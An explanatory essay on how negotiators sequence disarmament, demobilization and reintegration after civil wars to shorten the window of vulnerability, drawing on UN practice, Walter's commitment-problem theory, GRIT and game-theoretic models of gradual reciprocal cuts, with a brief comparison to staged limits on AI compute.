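# Sequencing disarmament, demobilization and reintegration to limit the window of vulnerability

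## What disarmament, demobilization and reintegration involve

Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) most often takes place at the end of a civil war. Disarmament means collecting weapons from members of armies and armed groups, demobilization means disbanding their units, and reintegration means returning them to civilian life. The United Nations took up this work in Central America in 1990, when it supported the demobilization of the Nicaraguan Resistance, the rebels known as the Contras. The DDR Section at UN headquarters counts more than 30 countries where the UN has done this work in the 35 years since. Programmes can be very large. In Liberia, 101,496 fighters and associates had disarmed and demobilized by the end of October 2004, about thirteen months after a UN mission arrived.

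The order of the steps matters because weapons are also protection. A party that hands them over before its enemy has delivered anything in return enters a window of vulnerability, the period in which it has given up its means of defence and does not yet have other reliable protection. Sequencing is the attempt to keep this period short by arranging who does what and when.

### The usual order, and one fighter's way through it

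UN practitioners work from a set of manuals called the Integrated DDR Standards, or IDDRS. The definitions in the United Nations' *IDDRS 2.10 The UN Approach to DDR* come from a May 2005 note by the Secretary-General. Under these definitions, disarmament covers the collection, documentation, control and disposal of everything from small arms to heavy weapons, and often includes civilians' weapons. Demobilization is the formal and controlled discharge of active combatants. They are first processed at a designated site, then receive a package of short-term help called reinsertion, which can last up to a year. Reintegration is the process of gaining civilian status and a sustainable income, and has no fixed end.

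Disarmament usually comes first. *IDDRS 4.10 Disarmament* (United Nations, 2022) describes it as a voluntary and highly symbolic handover of weapons. The traditional method of demobilization is cantonment, which means gathering fighters in agreed camps where observers can count and watch them.

The United Nations' *IDDRS 4.20 Demobilization* (2023) describes what then happens to each individual, most of which is paperwork. Staff at the camp first check that the newcomer really belonged to an armed force or group. They may ask where particular battles took place or who the senior commanders were. They need to check because benefits attract outsiders, and because commanders sometimes recruit civilians just before a programme opens in order to take a cut of the payments. Those who pass give their name, age and contact details, often with a fingerprint so that nobody can go through twice, and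 sign a form accepting the terms. An interviewer asks about their schooling, skills, family and plans, and a medical team checks their physical and mental health. Briefings cover what to expect at home, including what to do if the community refuses to take them back. At the end, each fighter receives a discharge certificate, which formally makes them a civilian.

The United Nations wants all of this to take between a week and a month, with no more than 600 people at a site. Reinsertion support follows, in the form of cash, vouchers, goods or paid public works. The next stage varies by country. In Sierra Leone, former fighters could join the army, return to school with fees paid, train in a trade for six to nine months, or train in farming and receive tools and seeds to start. Kelvin Ong, a former head of the UN DDR Section, notes in his handbook for mediators, *Managing Fighting Forces* (2012),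 that these options took time to set up, so a stopgap programme had to occupy people in the most volatile areas. The programme employed some 6,000 former fighters, by the UN DDR Section's count.

Funding partly explains these gaps. UN member states pay for disarmament, demobilization and reinsertion in peacekeeping missions through compulsory contributions, but governments and their partners must raise money for reintegration separately. Fighters therefore give up their weapons during the well-funded part of the process, then wait for livelihoods that depend on donors.

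Camps can also last far longer than planned. Under South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement, cantonment was supposed to take several months but lasted more than three years. The UN DDR Section's *Lessons Learned from Cantonment Exercises within DDR Processes* (2025) mentions reports of combatants starving to death in the camps and says most of the soldiers left for their villages. Even a well-supplied camp carries risks for both sides. It concentrates fighters in a known place, which can alarm them because they are an easy target, and it keeps their units together with time to train, which can alarm their enemy.

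### Who disarms, and why promises are hard to believe

The two sides of a civil war seldom disarm in the same way, because one of them is the state and expects to keep an army. The United Nations uses "disbanding" for armed groups and "rightsizing" for armed forces, meaning that the government cuts or restructures its troops. It observes that the two kinds of programme differ little administratively, since both register people and weapons and both need support for those who leave. The military difference is very large, because a completed programme leaves the government with a smaller army and the rebels with none.

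There are exceptions. In Liberia in 2003, the government agreed to put its own forces through the same programme as the two rebel movements. In Nepal in 2006, the army stayed in its barracks while the Maoist rebels stayed in camps. But the Nepali army had grown from 46,000 to 96,000 soldiers during the war, and confining it to barracks did not disband it.

The asymmetry helps to explain a common deadlock, in which a government demands disarmament before it will talk and the rebels refuse. This happened in Mali before the 2013 elections, when the government faced the MNLA, a separatist movement in the north. Mediators looked for an arrangement short of disarmament. According to the UN DDR Section, they considered four options, ranging from restrictions on movement for fighters who stayed where they were to full encampment with weapons in storage provided by the UN mission. The process began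 with the less restrictive options. As the government made concessions on northern autonomy, it pressed harder for full encampment, as one might expect from a party that wants something in return.

A commitment problem causes the deadlock. A party cannot make its promise believable because it will benefit from breaking that promise once the other side has complied.

Suppose a government promises rebels ten seats in parliament if they hand in their rifles. Once it has the rifles, it can refuse to give them the seats without penalty. The rebels foresee this, so they keep their rifles.

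The government in the example has the same difficulty even if it fully intends to hand over the seats, because the other side cannot see its intentions, which may change, and a successor may not share them. Both sides can prefer the bargain to more war and still fail to reach it. The political scientist Barbara Walter built an influential theory on this point to explain why civil wars are so hard to settle by negotiation.

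Inspection does not solve this problem, because inspectors rarely know how many fighters and weapons a party really has. Verification means checking by agreed means that a party has done what it promised, and in DDR it consists largely of counting the fighters in the camp and the weapons in the store. Ong gives examples of both overstated and understated totals. Cambodia's factions are widely believed to have exaggerated their numbers by about two-thirds to strengthen their hand in the talks. In Aceh, in Indonesia, the rebel movement GAM claimed 3,500 fighters during negotiations and turned out to have 10,000. In Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia, a programme in the 1990s took in 9,680 firearms and more than two million rounds of ammunition, but a demobilized commander estimated that 22 large caches were never found.

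Ong treats much of this concealment as insurance in case the peace process fails, and advises mediators to expect it. That seems right, and it makes verification harder to interpret, because a buried cache looks the same whether its owners plan an attack or fear one. Even a perfect count covers only what a party has done so far, so it cannot show that the stronger side will keep its promise to behave well after the weaker one has disarmed. The rebels in the example doubted that promise.

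### The choices open to negotiators

If neither trust nor counting is enough, the design of the agreement must help limit each side's vulnerability. One design choice is how much each side gives up at a time. Ong distinguishes four designs that mediators have tried, which distribute that vulnerability quite differently.

| Design | What happens to the forces | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
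| Simultaneous DDR | All forces go through the programme at the same time | Liberia, 2003 | A political dispute can stall the whole process |
| Integration, then phased demobilization | Rebels join an enlarged national army, which shrinks later | Burundi | The state must pay for a very large army in the meantime |
| Cantonment before further negotiation | Forces wait in camps or barracks while talks continue | Nepal, 2006 | The camps have no clear end date, and the best fighters and weapons may stay outside |
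| DDR tied to political milestones | Forces demobilize in stages as reforms take effect | El Salvador, 1992 | Fighters spend longer in camps |

Simultaneous disarmament leaves neither side waiting for the other, but Ong thinks it works best when the parties have already settled the main political questions and an international force can protect everyone. These conditions are hard to meet. Where trust is low, he considers phased disarmament more useful. However, smaller steps mean a longer process and more time in camps of the kind that went wrong in South Sudan.

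Phasing also raises the question of what each side receives in return for each step. The government might match a reduction in rebel forces with a reduction in its own, or with another concession, such as a troop withdrawal, a change in the law or a grant of land. The FMLN rebels in El Salvador were strong enough to refuse any DDR programme that did not run alongside political and security reforms. A weaker movement may have to accept fewer concessions or wait longer for them.

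The government can take the collected weapons, an outside mission can hold them, or the parties can destroy them. In Nepal, they stayed in locked containers inside the rebels' own camps. These arrangements differ in reversibility, meaning how quickly and easily a party can undo its disarmament. Fighters can take rifles back out of a container, which reassures them but worries everyone else. Destroying the rifles rules this out, but leaves their former owners with nothing to fall back on if the other side cheats.

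Negotiators must also decide whether elections come before or after demobilization, and who will protect the parties in the meantime. For protection, they usually consider a third-party guarantor, an outside state or organization that promises to protect the parties or punish violations while they carry out the agreement. The value of the guarantee depends on whether the parties believe the guarantor will act, so it can suffer from a commitment problem too.

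Former fighters may still need protection after the last camp has closed. The United Nations warns that groups still fighting may track down former members who have gone home, to punish them or force them back into the ranks, and may threaten their families. Those who hold power after the settlement can also be a danger. Ong recommends legal safeguards to protect demobilized veterans from abuse and discrimination by political leaders, and wants the settlement to assure fighters that whoever wins a future election will honour the promises made to them. Such safeguards are themselves promises by the state, so they help most where courts or outside backers can enforce them.

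### Starting without a peace agreement

All of this assumes there is an agreement to sequence. The United Nations still lists four preconditions for a full DDR programme: a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the peace process, willingness to take part, and a minimum guarantee of security. The list is sensible but a little circular, since enemies lack trust and security when they start discussing disarmament. Ong tells mediators that absolute trust may never come.

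In many recent wars the preconditions are missing. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Evolving Nature of DDR* (2021) points to a shortage of meaningful political settlements and to armed groups that keep splitting. UN practice has changed in response. *Sequencing Next Generation Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration in Peace Processes* (Muggah and O'Donnell, 2015) describes a shift from a carefully sequenced set of activities under a peace agreement to a much wider range of security and development measures. Under the revised UN approach, launched in 2019, practitioners can now support people who leave an armed group while the war continues, run local projects to reduce violence, or help communities manage weapons that nobody is ready to surrender. Cantonment has become one option among several, and mobile teams or existing buildings often replace camps.

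Programmes can therefore reverse the traditional order or skip a step. In Afghanistan, planners designed a reintegration programme that let insurgents return to their communities without formally disarming. In Mali, the parties to the 2015 peace agreement chose to begin by integrating fighters into the national forces, so eight cantonment sites that the UN mission had helped build, at about $1 million each, stood unused.

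This flexibility removes the fixed sequence but does little to remove the exposure. A fighter who leaves during a war may have no signed promise to rely on and former comrades close by. The group left behind also has reason to worry, because its fighters disarm without the group getting anything in return. The United Nations acknowledges that states sometimes offer safe exits to weaken a group and make it easier to defeat.

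Proposals for staged limits on artificial intelligence raise the same question of who moves first. Many of them concern compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, measured by processing capacity. A country that caps its compute while a rival only promises to follow may fall behind. Like the offer of seats in parliament, the rival's promise is weak because the rival gains most from breaking it after the first country has complied. The comparison is limited because the first mover initially risks its lead in technology, not its physical safety. But the negotiators would face many of the same choices about the size of each step, what a side gets in return for it and how easily either side could reverse it.

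## Why the side that disarms first is exposed

When two states end a war by agreement, both usually keep their armies. Each can pull back behind its border, strengthen its defences and watch for signs of another attack. The parties to a civil war must instead share a country under one government and, in principle, one army, so at least one of them has to give up the force that has protected it.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this difference explains why civil wars so seldom end in negotiated settlements. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended that way, compared with 20% of civil wars. Yet enemies in civil wars talked fairly often. They held formal negotiations in 17 of the period's 41 civil wars, and in 94% of those they drafted at least a ceasefire. Walter therefore doubted the usual explanations, which were that civil-war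 enemies hate each other too much to compromise or fight over things that nobody can divide.

Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, counts eight of 17 negotiations as successes, meaning that the parties carried out a settlement and stayed at peace for at least five years. In four others the parties never reached a settlement, and in the remaining five (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda) they reached one and then went back to war. Walter (2002), in *Committing to Peace*, found that the parties to civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992 never carried out almost half of the agreements they signed. The number of cases is small, but it is hard to explain why so many signed agreements failed if the main difficulty was agreeing on terms.

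### How complying weakens a party

States can limit the damage from a broken treaty by finding allies, setting up buffer zones, monitoring each other's forces and cutting off trade as a punishment, though none of these measures is foolproof. Walter points out that a state with strong defences would be no worse off after a surprise attack than before the settlement, and might even have used the pause to restock.

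To comply with a peace deal, a party to a civil war must send its soldiers home, hand in their weapons and leave the territory it holds. Those soldiers and that territory made its enemy bargain, so each step leaves the party less able to enforce the rest of the deal and less likely to survive if the deal fails. No neutral police force or court is ready to take over, because the new institutions are untested and many of their staff belonged to one side or the other.

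The commitment problem is severe because the enemy will soon be able to attack a side that disarms or shut it out of power. Walter concludes that the parties will often refuse a settlement they both prefer to war unless an outside power guarantees their safety while they disarm.

The 1940–1990 record fits this well. An outside power gave such a guarantee in six of the 17 negotiations, and all six settlements held. Only two of the other eleven succeeded, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In Colombia the national army had stayed largely out of the war, leaving the fighting to small bands of armed peasants. In Yemen the royalist rebels had no regular army and had to negotiate with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. Walter argues that the parties could skip the dangerous period because they had no standing partisan armies to disband. This is plausible, but explaining two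 exceptions after the fact is easier than predicting them.

Separatist wars fit the theory less well. Rebels who win their own state can keep their own army, so the theory implies that these wars should be easier to settle. The parties settled only one of seven, in Sudan, where they chose a federal arrangement over partition. Walter suggests that governments refuse to part with territory because they would look weak to other challengers. If so, something other than the danger of disarming blocked those settlements.

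### How small a risk is enough

A hypothetical example shows why a party might reject a deal it wants. The table gives each outcome's score relative to continued war, which is set at zero.

| Outcome | Rebels | Government |
|---|---|---|
| The war continues | 0 | 0 |
| The rebels disarm and the government keeps its promises | +10 | +10 |
| The rebels disarm and the government attacks them | −90 | +15 |

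Both sides prefer a lasting settlement to more war, but this government would gain even more by attacking after the rebels disarm. Rebels who were sure of that would refuse to disarm. Usually they are unsure, because the government might lose foreign aid or its own voters' support if it attacked, and its true score for attacking could then be well below 10.

If the rebels put the chance of a government attack at p, disarming is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, to them. This is zero when p is 10%. Above that, they do better to keep fighting, even if they think the government is almost 90% likely to keep its word. More generally, if G is what they gain from a peace that holds and L is what they lose from betrayal, both measured against continued war, the largest risk they can accept is G/(G + L).

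Walter makes the stronger claim that a disarmament plan may be 95% free of risk and still too dangerous for the groups involved. By the formula, a 5% risk is too much only if the loss from betrayal is more than 19 times the gain from peace. That ratio seems quite possible for a group that fears massacre, but it is implausible for a party that risks losing a few ministries. Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, describe a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast in which even a small chance of genocide can lead a group to choose conflict.

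A ruinous war also makes peace more valuable and narrows the difference between fighting on and being betrayed. If G rises to 30 and L falls to 70, the rebels can accept a 30% risk. Walter's data partly support this. Across all 41 wars, long wars and those that killed a larger share of the population were more likely to end in settlement. But among the 17 wars with negotiations, neither length nor death rate was clearly related to success. Heavy losses may lead enemies to negotiate without making them feel much safer about what follows a settlement.

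### The window as a timeline

The window of vulnerability lasts from the time a party becomes too weak to defend itself until it can rely on some other protection, such as a national army in which its own officers serve.

Suppose a rebel movement has 10,000 fighters, needs 6,000 to hold off an attack and demobilizes 1,000 a month. The new army will be ready at the end of month 12.

| End of month | Rebel fighters left | Protection |
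|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Their own force |
| 4 | 6,000 | Their own force, only just sufficient |
| 5 | 5,000 | None that they can rely on |
| 10 | 0 | None that they can rely on |
| 12 | 0 | The new national army |

The window opens just after month 4 and lasts eight months. If the rebels demobilized 500 fighters a month instead, their force would not fall to 6,000 until month 8, and the window would last four months. Reducing the government's forces would also help, because the rebels would then need fewer fighters to defend themselves. Having the new army ready sooner would help too.

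These dates affect the decision to disarm. If the rebels see a 1% chance of attack in each exposed month, their total risk over eight months is about 7.7%, which is below the 10% limit in the earlier example. If the new army is three months late, the window lasts eleven months and the risk rises to about 10.5%. A modest delay can therefore lead the rebels to refuse a deal they would have accepted, even if no one's intentions have changed.

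Assuming a constant monthly risk is probably too optimistic. An enemy that plans to attack has reason to wait until the rebels are weakest, so halving the window may not halve the danger. Walter raises this objection to gradual disarmament in general and has a similar doubt about monitoring, since early warning gives a party time to rearm but does not remove the risk of an attack. In the example, a warning in month 5 might let the rebels call back the thousand fighters who had just left, but by month 11 they would have to rebuild a whole army.

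The second date may also never arrive. A new army can formally exist while its commanders remain loyal to one side, leaving a party that disarmed in exchange for the army's protection exposed indefinitely.

### How fear can break an honest deal

In the payoff example, p is the rebels' estimate of the chance that the government will attack. If they put it too high, the deal will fail even if the government has no plan to attack. In Weingast's model, as Lake and Rothchild explain it, a group only has to fear that the other side might be aggressive, not believe that it is.

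Disarmament tends to feed this fear. In an ordinary security dilemma, one side arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Walter describes disarmament after a civil war as the same problem in reverse. As a group gives up weapons, it feels more vulnerable, so it becomes more sensitive to possible violations and less willing to carry out its own part.

Suppose the rebels initially see a 6% chance that the government is planning an attack, low enough for them to accept the deal. In month 3, government troops move close to one of their camps. The rebels think that a government planning an attack would make such a move half the time, while an honest one might do it one time in five for some ordinary reason. By Bayes' rule, the sighting raises their estimate to about 14%. That is more risk than they will accept, so they stop handing in weapons while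 they can still defend themselves.

The government now sees rebels who have broken the agreement and still have most of their fighters. It may stop its own withdrawals or put its troops on alert, which confirms the rebels' suspicions. Lake and Rothchild add that the danger is greatest where striking first brings a military advantage, because a group that wants only safety may then attack to avoid something worse. This can happen without either side lying, although to outsiders it would look much like bad faith.

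Distrust of this kind recurs in the negotiations that Walter examined. In Nigeria's civil war of 1967–1970, the secessionist Ibo feared that the government would massacre them after a ceasefire, while the government feared that the secessionists would use the pause to rearm. In China, the Nationalists and Communists agreed in 1946 on a coalition government and a single army, then returned to war. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1949 that their distrust "proved too deep-seated to permit final agreement". These cases show that each side took the danger seriously, but they cannot show that fear alone caused the failures, since some of these leaders may well have intended to cheat.

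### Hidden weapons as insurance

Walter assumes that a party which complies ends up defenceless, but many parties avoid this by cheating a little. Ong advises mediators to expect some concealment as insurance, which implies that the window is often less dangerous in practice than in theory. Joanna Spear, who studied demobilization for a research project on sixteen peace agreements, goes further and suggests that limited deception may sometimes stabilize a settlement by making the parties feel less vulnerable.

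In the payoff example, a buried cache that let the rebels resist a surprise attack might reduce their loss if betrayed from 90 to 40. The largest risk of betrayal they could accept would then rise from 10% to 20%, and they might sign a deal they would otherwise refuse.

Mozambique is the best case for Spear's view. Stedman (2001), in *Implementing Peace Agreements in Civil Wars*, which summarizes the project's findings, reports that the two sides were said to have hidden hundreds of thousands of weapons. The UN mission did not eliminate them, yet the peace held. However, most of the soldiers had demobilized, and hidden rifles are of limited use for an offensive without organized units to carry them. Stedman also notes that the Mozambican rebels, RENAMO, had little to gain from returning to war, whereas the UNITA rebels in Angola could sell diamonds. The caches may have reassured people, but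 they were not the only possible reason the peace held.

Some weapons stay hidden without a deliberate policy of concealment. In per Concordiam's *How Peace Came to Northern Ireland*, Colin Halliday, a former loyalist paramilitary, recalls that members acquired weapons on their own and that nobody knew what others had. The leader of such a group could not hand over everything even if he wanted to. Police and former paramilitaries confirm that some arms remain in Northern Ireland, and the article calls them a potential insurance policy for the groups that hold them.

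Forces that one party keeps as insurance threaten the other. Walter warns that hiding weapons or holding back elite troops can set off the spiral of fear. Spear found that parties also kept troops back to intimidate voters or to attack a rival that had already complied. Ignoring missing soldiers or weapons is therefore risky. In Angola, according to Stedman, the UN avoided confronting violations and later falsely certified that UNITA had demobilized. In Rwanda, UN headquarters stopped its peacekeepers from aggressively investigating reports of hidden arms. Both settlements collapsed, and mass killing followed.

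Insurance seems safer when both sides know about it. Walter found that letting each side keep weapons the other could see made them more willing to carry out the treaty. Some forms of insurance limit the harm from betrayal without giving either side a better chance of winning a new war. Under Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement, many of the camps for rebel fighters were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the fighters could escape quickly. White settlers could keep British citizenship and leave if they had to.

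### When the government keeps its army

Walter describes both sides as giving up their separate forces. This description fits Zimbabwe reasonably well, since the negotiations covered its future army. Ian Smith, the white leader of what was then Rhodesia, wanted white control of the army and police during the transition in case the other side went back on the agreement. Robert Mugabe, who led one wing of the rebels, said he would rather have Smith hold every seat in parliament and the rebels control the army than the reverse.

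In many other settlements, the government keeps its army and only the rebels disband. The government still takes a risk, but a smaller one. Suppose it would gain 10 from peace and lose 10 if the rebels cheated. By the formula above, it can accept up to a 50% chance of cheating, while the rebels in the original example can accept only 10%. If each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will cheat, the government will sign and the rebels will refuse.

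The two sides are also most exposed at different times. A government's risk is highest early, when it has halted its offensive and the rebels still have their weapons. The Nigerian government made this complaint about a ceasefire. As a government collects weapons, its risk falls and the rebels' risk rises. This difference adds to deadlocks like the one in Mali.

Walter's theory therefore fits rebels better than governments. A government that keeps its army mainly has to make its own promises believable. Lake and Rothchild describe a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which the balance of power between two groups is shifting. The group growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now. One-sided disarmament is a deliberate shift of this kind.

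A government could try to prove its good faith by cutting its own forces first. Walter is doubtful about such signals because the convincing ones are dangerous to send, and a side that plans to cheat can easily send the others too. But the stronger side faces much less danger. A government with 50,000 soldiers facing 5,000 rebels could send 10,000 soldiers home at little risk. The rebels might still object that the remaining 40,000 are more than enough to defeat them.

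## Dividing disarmament into small reciprocal steps

If a single cut by the stronger side does not reassure its enemies, both sides can continue disarming in small reciprocal steps. One side makes a limited cut, the other matches it, and they repeat the exchange. If one side cheats, the other loses only the forces it cut in that step rather than its whole army.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

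The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known version of this idea for the Cold War in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Each superpower was waiting for the other to concede something, and Osgood wanted one of them to act first, on its own.

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of Osgood's rules. The side that starts should announce each initiative before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite some response. It should continue for a considerable time even without a response. It should decide how much to risk based on how much the other side has reciprocated so far. The initiatives should cover culture, science and trade as well as weapons, and the opponent should not be able to predict where the next one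 will come. They should also be sincere, because Osgood thought allies and enemies would soon notice if they were not.

In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains that Osgood wanted the United States to take a step small and reversible enough not to harm its security, but large enough to convince the Soviet Union that something had really changed. If the Soviet Union made a comparable response, the United States would then take a bigger step.

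Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, compare GRIT with two other strategies, using warheads on missiles as an example. Under GRIT, a government removes 50 warheads, announces that it will remove more, and invites its rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50, asks for nothing, and removes more only if the rival responds. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival does the same or the equivalent. GRIT therefore puts the heaviest burden on whoever goes first, who must take several steps that may go unanswered. A superpower with thousands of warheads can bear that burden, but a rebel movement that has 6,500 fighters and needs 6,000 to survive cannot.

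The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of GRIT in laboratory games in the 1970s and 1980s. Volunteers repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. The volunteers tended to cooperate more when the partner announced cooperative moves in advance and then made them, which supports Osgood's rules about announcing initiatives and carrying them out. But the volunteers had little to lose by trusting the wrong partner, so the games are weak evidence of how people would act when their lives are at risk.

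The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied how great powers responded to each other. Bunn and Holloway summarize the quantitative evidence as showing that GRIT worked much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single friendly act with no request attached could not overcome bureaucratic inertia on the other side.

### The disputed cases of 1963 and 1991

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. A treaty banning all but underground tests soon followed. The two governments later froze their military budgets, cut production of material for bombs, and withdrew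 some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies.

Matthew Bunn treats this as a success for GRIT and writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator and Matthew Bunn's father, partly disagrees with his son. He and Holloway find the speech's language close to GRIT but point out that Kennedy made the test halt conditional on Soviet restraint. They conclude from the wider Cold War record that conditional reciprocity produced results most often.

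Accounts also differ on why and when the thaw ended. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought Washington slowed down because the Soviet Union had begun offering its own initiatives. West Germany was objecting, an election was approaching, and the administration risked losing control of the process. Bunn and Holloway date the end later, to Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation in Vietnam from 1965. In either case, both sides could still restore whatever they had given up.

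Khrushchev had already tried large unconditional cuts, reducing the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic weakness had forced on him, and made none in return. Khrushchev was also threatening the West with missiles, so he fell short of Osgood's standard of sincerity. He abandoned the last round of cuts in 1961, during the crisis over Berlin.

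The largest reductions came at the end of the Cold War. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch calls them "unilateral-reciprocal". On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin followed the next day. The US stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

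The speed is impressive, but it is less clear that Bush's offer caused the Soviet cuts. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, found that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, add that Moscow agreed for much the same reasons as Washington. Moscow therefore probably needed little persuading. The commitments also had no legal force and no verification. NTI, a US organization that works to reduce nuclear threats, estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons left service but considers compliance hard to establish.

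In both 1963 and 1991, each side kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, so neither entered a window of vulnerability. The cases are evidence that governments can start exchanging cuts, but they are weaker evidence that enemies can finish disarming this way.

### Why the first step has to cost something

An initiative reduces suspicion only if a dishonest party would hesitate to copy it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that reassurance is possible when trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

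Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model as a two-round game. Each side is either honest or hostile and does not know which the other is. An honest side likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates.

| Outcome of the second round | Payoff to an honest side | Payoff to a hostile side |
|---|---|---|
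| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by s, the size of the first step relative to what comes later. Let t be the probability each side assigns to the other being honest.

A hostile side that pretends to be honest in the first round gives up s, whatever the other side does. It then has a chance t of exploiting an honest partner in the second round, for an expected gain of 2t. Pretending therefore has no net benefit once s reaches 2t.

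By cooperating in the first round instead of cheating, an honest side gains s if the other side is honest and loses s if the other side is hostile. Its expected loss is s(1 − 2t). In return, it gets a chance t of mutual cooperation later, and that chance is again worth 2t. When t is below one half, it will cooperate as long as s is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

If t is 10%, the first step must be between 20% and 25% of the later stakes, because a hostile side would often copy a smaller step and an honest side would refuse a larger one. Kydd concludes that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. That is true in the model, but at a t of 5% the range is only 10% to about 11%, so enemies who cannot measure each other's payoffs would need luck to choose a step within it.

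Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Honest pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's argument implies. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative opening moves came from honest players, so such a move was weak evidence of honesty. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% did. But a well-chosen first step often wasn't enough when initial trust was low. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting an honest partner, honest pairs still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

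Handing in broken rifles does little to show that an armed group is committed to disarming, because a group that planned to cheat would willingly do the same. Disbanding an elite unit is more convincing, because a group planning to attack would want to keep it.

### How fast the steps can go

Suppose each side knows that the other will cheat whenever it gains by cheating, so neither can prove itself honest. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) analyse how far such parties can cooperate if neither can reverse its actions. They mention disarmament as an example, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild, and credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the basic idea in 1960. If cuts are permanent, a side can punish cheating only by refusing further cuts. Disarming fully in one step fails because it leaves no further cuts to refuse.

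In the simplest version of the model, each side gains b per period for every unit the other has cut and loses c per period for every unit it has cut itself. The gain b is larger than c, so both benefit if both cut. If either side skips a step, all cuts stop for good. A benefit one round later is worth d times as much as the same benefit now. The value of d falls if the rounds are far apart or the parties doubt that the process will last.

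Suppose the schedule calls for each side to cut one unit now and r units in the next round, with every later step shrinking by the same ratio. A side that skips the present cut saves c per period. It also loses the rival's next cut, which would have been worth b × r per period from the following round, or d × b × r when valued today. Every later pair of steps involves the same comparison on a smaller scale. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if

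d × b × r ≥ c, which means r ≥ c/(d × b).

The ratio must also be below 1, or the cuts would never shrink and would add up to more than either side has. A schedule can work only if d is greater than c/b.

With b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0.95, r must be at least 1/1.9, or about 0.53. At that ratio, the first step can cover 47% of the total planned cut, and each later step is a little over half the size of the one before. If the parties have much less confidence in the process and d is only 0.6, the minimum r rises to 0.83 and they must disarm far more slowly.

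| Round | Cut at d = 0.95 | Total so far | Cut at d = 0.6 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 47.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 72.3% | 13.9% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 85.4% | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 92.3% | 9.6% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 96.0% | 8.0% | 59.8% |

In the faster schedule, a side that skips the first cut saves 47.4 per period. Its rival then withholds a second cut of 24.9, which would have been worth 24.9 × 2 × 0.95, or 47.4, to the side that cheated. The two amounts are equal, so if the first step were any larger, a side would gain more by cheating than by complying.

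No schedule of this kind can have a known last step. Suppose the parties agree to five equal cuts of 20%. In round five, neither side has any future cuts by the other to lose, so both skip it. Both can foresee this in round four, so they treat the fourth cut as the last and skip it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody cuts anything. The shrinking schedule avoids this problem because there is always another cut to come, but the parties never quite finish. After ten rounds at the faster pace, less than 0.2% of the planned cut remains. Even that small remainder matters a good deal if it is the leader's bodyguard rather than a few old rifles.

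In a version of the model where each further cut hurts more than the last, as seems likely when a force is running short of soldiers, Lockwood and Thomas find that the parties stop short of the level of cuts that would be best for both. In their example, with d at 0.8, they only approach 80% of that level. Patient sides can do almost as well by taking turns as by cutting together.

A more surprising result is that making disarmament slightly reversible helps. It makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat can rearm as well as stop disarming. But it also lets the other side punish cheating more severely, and when reversibility is small, this second effect is larger. The result assumes that the victim survives to rearm, which a weak party doubts.

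The model also assumes the two sides are identical. If rebels lose 1.5 for each unit they cut while the government loses 1, a shared schedule has to suit the rebels, and r rises to 0.79.

Kydd starts with small steps and builds up, while Lockwood and Thomas start with large steps and taper off, because they address different obstacles. Enemies who suspect each other of planning an attack have reason to begin with a small step that still requires some sacrifice. Once they have dealt with that suspicion, they can take larger steps, but they then need to return to smaller ones so that each side still has something to lose near the end.

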